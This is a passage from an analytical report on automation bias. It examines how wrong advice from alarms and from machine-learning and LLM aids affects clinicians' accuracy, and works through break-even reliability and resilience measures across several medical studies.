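| Weak warning: number of warnings | 41 | 36 |
| Weak warning: share true | 49% | 7% |

Users learn more from the detector, although it is no more sensitive than before. When events are common, a busy pilot could respond to a strong warning at once and finish the current task before checking a weak one. That might reduce the delays that false alarms caused in the UAV experiment.

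The same table shows how a graded alarm could do harm. When events are rare, 36 of the 42 warnings are weak and only 7% of those are true, so users may learn to ignore weak warnings. If they did, they would respond to fewer than a third of events, whereas the ordinary alarm would have sounded for four-fifths. Even among strong warnings, about three in four would be false. Users also have to tell the grades apart while doing another task.

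Wickens and Colcombe concluded from their cockpit experiments that the potential benefits of likelihood alerts needed more research. An ideal user with no other task would gain little from graded alerts. In the earlier example, knowing the strength of the aid's evidence raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%. Any larger benefit would have to come from better timing, so an experiment should give people a demanding concurrent task and compare a graded alert with no alert and with an ordinary alert based on the same detector.

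## Do machine-learning aids cause the same harm?

Professionals who see wrong output from a machine-learning aid often do worse on that case than they would have alone. There is much less evidence that such aids make people worse on average. Average accuracy rose with the aid in most of the recent studies that measured it.

A machine-learning aid uses patterns learned from examples. It may be a classifier, which sorts images or records into categories, or a large language model (LLM), which writes its advice as text. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine.

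### Clinical decision support

Medical software gave wrong advice long before LLMs. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on programs that advise clinicians. Most studies found better overall performance with the programs, but the studies often did not identify the new errors that the programs introduced. The review cites an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for a program's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

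That 6% is a share of all cases, so it depends on both how often the program was wrong and how readily clinicians accepted its wrong advice. If a program is wrong in 1 of every 100 cases, the rate can't exceed 1%, even if clinicians accept all its advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment with mammograms that separated the two. Dratsch and colleagues wrote suggested ratings themselves and presented them to 27 radiologists as the output of a new AI product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column of the table is calculated for those 40 mammograms, on which the suggestions were 70% reliable, like the advice in the icing experiment.

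| Readers | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Average at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience reduced both readers' trust in the suggestions and the damage the suggestions did, but neither by as much as half. The review doesn't report how readers scored without suggestions, so we don't know how reliable the suggestions had to be to avoid doing harm. They harmed inexperienced readers' performance on average if those readers would have rated more than 62% of the mammograms correctly alone. For very experienced readers, the threshold is 71%.

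### Pathologists and a real detection model

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with predictions from a working model that made its own errors. Each time, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers had trained the model on a single set of breast cancer images, and it was highly accurate on only about half the images in the experiment.

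Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert dropped a correct first judgment and followed the model to a wrong one. In another 29, the model led an expert to correct an error. By this count, following the model led to a net loss of nine correct judgments.

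But the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An estimate can become more accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. If the true share is 24% and an expert moves from 5% to 27%, the estimate is much closer but is now on the wrong side of the threshold. Whether the aid helped depends on whether the laboratory needs a good estimate or a correct decision about the test.

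The experts always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. No group judged the images twice without the model. Estimates of this kind vary from day to day, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. The 7% rate is still within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from the earlier review.

There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the estimates varied so much that this gap is less than 1.5 times its standard error. There is better evidence that experts relied on the model more when they had to hurry. Their average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without (p = 0.017), on a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it). The model still improved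 their estimates under both conditions, whereas the unreliable UAV alarms harmed performance when pilots were busy.

### Corrected errors and lost answers

The balance was much better when the aid was more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources of an LLM that searches medical literature, and could change their own. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made diagnoses from ear images before and after seeing a classifier's answer.

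| Task | Aided judgments | Errors corrected | Correct answers dropped for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell estimates | 560 | 29 (5%) | 38 (7%) |
| Skin disease questions | 736 | 110 (15%) | 17 (2%) |
| Ear images | 1,300 | 384 (30%) | at most 13 (1%) |

The clinicians who diagnosed ear images replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong one in 46 cases. In 33 of these, the first diagnosis had agreed with the classifier, so the clinicians can't have been giving in to a conflicting recommendation. Counting all 46 as automation bias would have made the problem look more than three times as large.

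Chanda and colleagues give enough detail to work out a break-even reliability. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| | Questions | Correct alone | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Advice wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Right advice raised scores by 16.1 percentage points and wrong advice lowered them by 18.5. These effects cancel out when the aid is right on about 53% of questions, or 18.5 / (18.5 + 16.1). This aid was right on 87.5%, so it could have been much less accurate and still have helped. Measuring both effects against the overall unaided score of 70.8% would put the break-even point at 66%, but it would count the difficulty of the questions the aid got wrong as harm caused by the aid.

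The study was not a randomised comparison, and a second look without advice might also have corrected some errors. But only one of the 46 physicians did worse after seeing the advice, and 37 did better.

### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

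The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the flawed-advice group scored about 62% on the other three. That group scored lower even though the physicians didn't have to read the advice. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

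The trial had no unaided group, so it can't establish either claim about harm. The aid with planted errors was worse than no aid only if these physicians would have scored above 73.3% alone. A 2026 trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also had no unaided group. It found that cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT-5.1 raised scores by 7.6 points when half the recommendations were wrong.

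Comparison with an unaided group can greatly change how much harm is attributed to an aid. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that suggested diagnoses during every consultation but showed them to only some physicians. The wrong suggestions were the system's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. About seven in ten of the matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestion would therefore probably have occurred without it. The difference between the groups suggests harm, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

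Two other studies support claim (a) more firmly. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) in brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as clear, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear with or without the AI.

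*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 medical studies that separated right from wrong advice. It also found that wrong advice often lowered performance and that experts were less susceptible. The mammogram results suggest that expertise rarely protects people fully. The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level of experience, too few to show that expertise gives full protection.

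### An aid that was usually wrong

A poor aid does not always do harm, even on difficult work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give. Five experts had rated every possible plan in advance.

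Each physician decided one case without advice. For the other cases, an AI system recommended one treatment, listed options to consider, or listed options to avoid, depending on the group.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

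The recommended treatment was optimal less than a third of the time, but physicians who saw it did at least as well as unaided physicians. Their apparent improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). None of the three kinds of advice had a significant effect compared with no advice.

These physicians chose the exact plan that the system recommended about 19 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not noticeably larger when the recommendation was good. But they also tended to adjust poor recommendations by choosing a plan one step away, such as one with slightly more fluid. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A pilot given wrong icing advice cannot adjust it this way, because there is no useful compromise between pushing the control column and pulling it.

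The result also complicates the case for less directive aids. Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (p = 0.002). Several said the recommendation made them reconsider the patient, while conflicting suggestions frustrated some who saw options to consider.

### Worse than the person, or worse than the better of the two?

Studies of human–AI teams often ask whether the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Amin and colleagues call this complementarity, and they use "impairment" for the effect studied in the icing and UAV experiments, where an aid makes people perform worse than they do alone. A team can fall short of complementarity without being impaired. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians with the aid were right on 82.6% of questions, compared with 70.8% for physicians alone and 87.5% for the aid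 alone.

Several trials of LLMs have a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*, access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial in 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but did not necessarily outscore GPT-4 alone. The same was true of diagnosis in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Reviews and meta-analyses published in 2026 found that results vary between studies.

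These findings are evidence that people leave some of a good aid's benefit unused, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did in the dot task, but not that the aid impairs their performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes the same habit in two experiments, where people kept giving weight to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

Some studies use a third baseline, in which another person takes the AI's place. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the final decision was right 80.8% of the time when an AI read the mammogram first and a person second, and 85.0% when two people read it. The AI's threshold produced too many false alarms, although second readers were better at overturning a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a person. This comparison does not show that the second reader would have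 done better alone.

### Measuring resilience to wrong advice

Liu proposes a test of what he calls demonstrated resilience: how well people preserve or recover their performance when an AI's advice gets worse. One version is the before-and-after comparison on cases with wrong advice. Liu reports two existing measures alongside it:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to correct advice, out of those where they were wrong and the AI was right.
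- Relative self-reliance is the share in which people keep their answer, out of those where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The first is g in the earlier break-even formula, and the second is 1 − f. The table shows Liu's results for two of the data sets he reanalysed, and Chanda and colleagues' results for comparison.

| | Art | Dermatology | Skin disease questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
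| Correct after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% | 33.7% |
| Change | −17.2 points | −7.1 points | −18.5 points |
| Relative AI reliance | 31% | 10% | 64% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 85% | 65% |

By the first measure, the dermatology professionals were the most resilient. But they switched to correct advice in only 10% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer in 15% of the cases where wrong advice could have misled them. They resisted advice in general, whether it was right or wrong.

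Whether such people gain on average depends on how often their first answers are wrong. In both data sets, the AI was right in 19 cases and wrong in five. By a rough calculation from these rates, right advice made up for wrong advice only if participants' first answers were wrong in more than about 15% of those 19 cases in the art task, or 19% in dermatology.

The same method can show that wrong advice did little damage. In a trip-planning task, accuracy on the misleading cases fell by an average of only 1.6 points after the advice. Final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six conditions, but accuracy before the advice had varied almost as much, so the range is not evidence of a large difference in resilience.

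Liu's other version follows performance over time. He divides performance after a drop in reliability by performance before it, and averages the shortfalls:

functional resilience = 1 − average shortfall

In a chess experiment, participants chose good moves 69.6% of the time before the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20%. They chose good moves 20.8% of the time over the next five trials and 32.8% over the five after that. These rates are 30% and 47% of the earlier level, which average to a functional resilience of about 0.39. Participants' first choices, made before they saw the advice, hardly changed, which is good evidence that the advice caused the loss.

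This version uses the wrong baseline for measuring harm, however, because the 69.6% is performance with a good aid. Someone who recognised that the aid had failed, ignored it and performed exactly as well as they would have unaided would still get a low score, although the bad aid had done them no harm. Liu's protocol also allows an unaided baseline, which would avoid this problem.

### Differences from the cockpit

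Unlike a failure alarm, an LLM can give a fluent, confident explanation for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this increases automation bias, but reports finding no direct test. The closest evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues' study of a system that cited sources for its advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited source supported the advice, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did.

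Apparent support also made physicians more than twice as likely to accept correct advice, and it accompanied 93 of the 110 corrected errors. But it raised f about eightfold and g only about twofold, which moves the break-even point in the wrong direction. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. An experiment that assigned sources at random could test whether the support itself made them accept the advice.

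An AI's errors may also be harder to recognise. A UAV pilot can see from a gauge that an alarm is false, but someone reading an ultrasound image has no equally quick check. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in about 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and 76% of those where it reported one falsely. Some would have made the same errors without the AI, and it still greatly improved their overall ability to distinguish images with a finding from those without.

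Experience with an aid may not correct the problem, even when the feedback is informative. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI that wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but struggled to learn this. The students with the miss-prone gauge alert became more watchful, but users who can't discover an aid's errors have little chance to do the same.

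A learned aid's reliability can also vary with the type of case. Across 6,928 past patients, the sepsis system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments clinicians had chosen. Among patients with many abnormal signs, the clinicians' treatments were associated with better outcomes, but the difference was not significant. The system did significantly worse relative to clinicians in this group than among other patients. An aid can be above its break-even reliability for routine cases and below it for the complex cases where clinicians most want help.

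Finally, the medical studies demanded less of their participants' attention. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes. The pathologists worked against a countdown, but it only limited their time for one task and didn't add a second. In the UAV simulator, pilots with attention to spare also did well with poor alarms. A physician looking after several patients at once is more like the busy pilot, and these studies can't show how an unreliable aid would affect that physician. Physicians with GPT-4 in the 2025 trial took longer over their tasks. On a ward, that extra time would have to come from other patients, and a score for the case at hand doesn't measure the effect on them.
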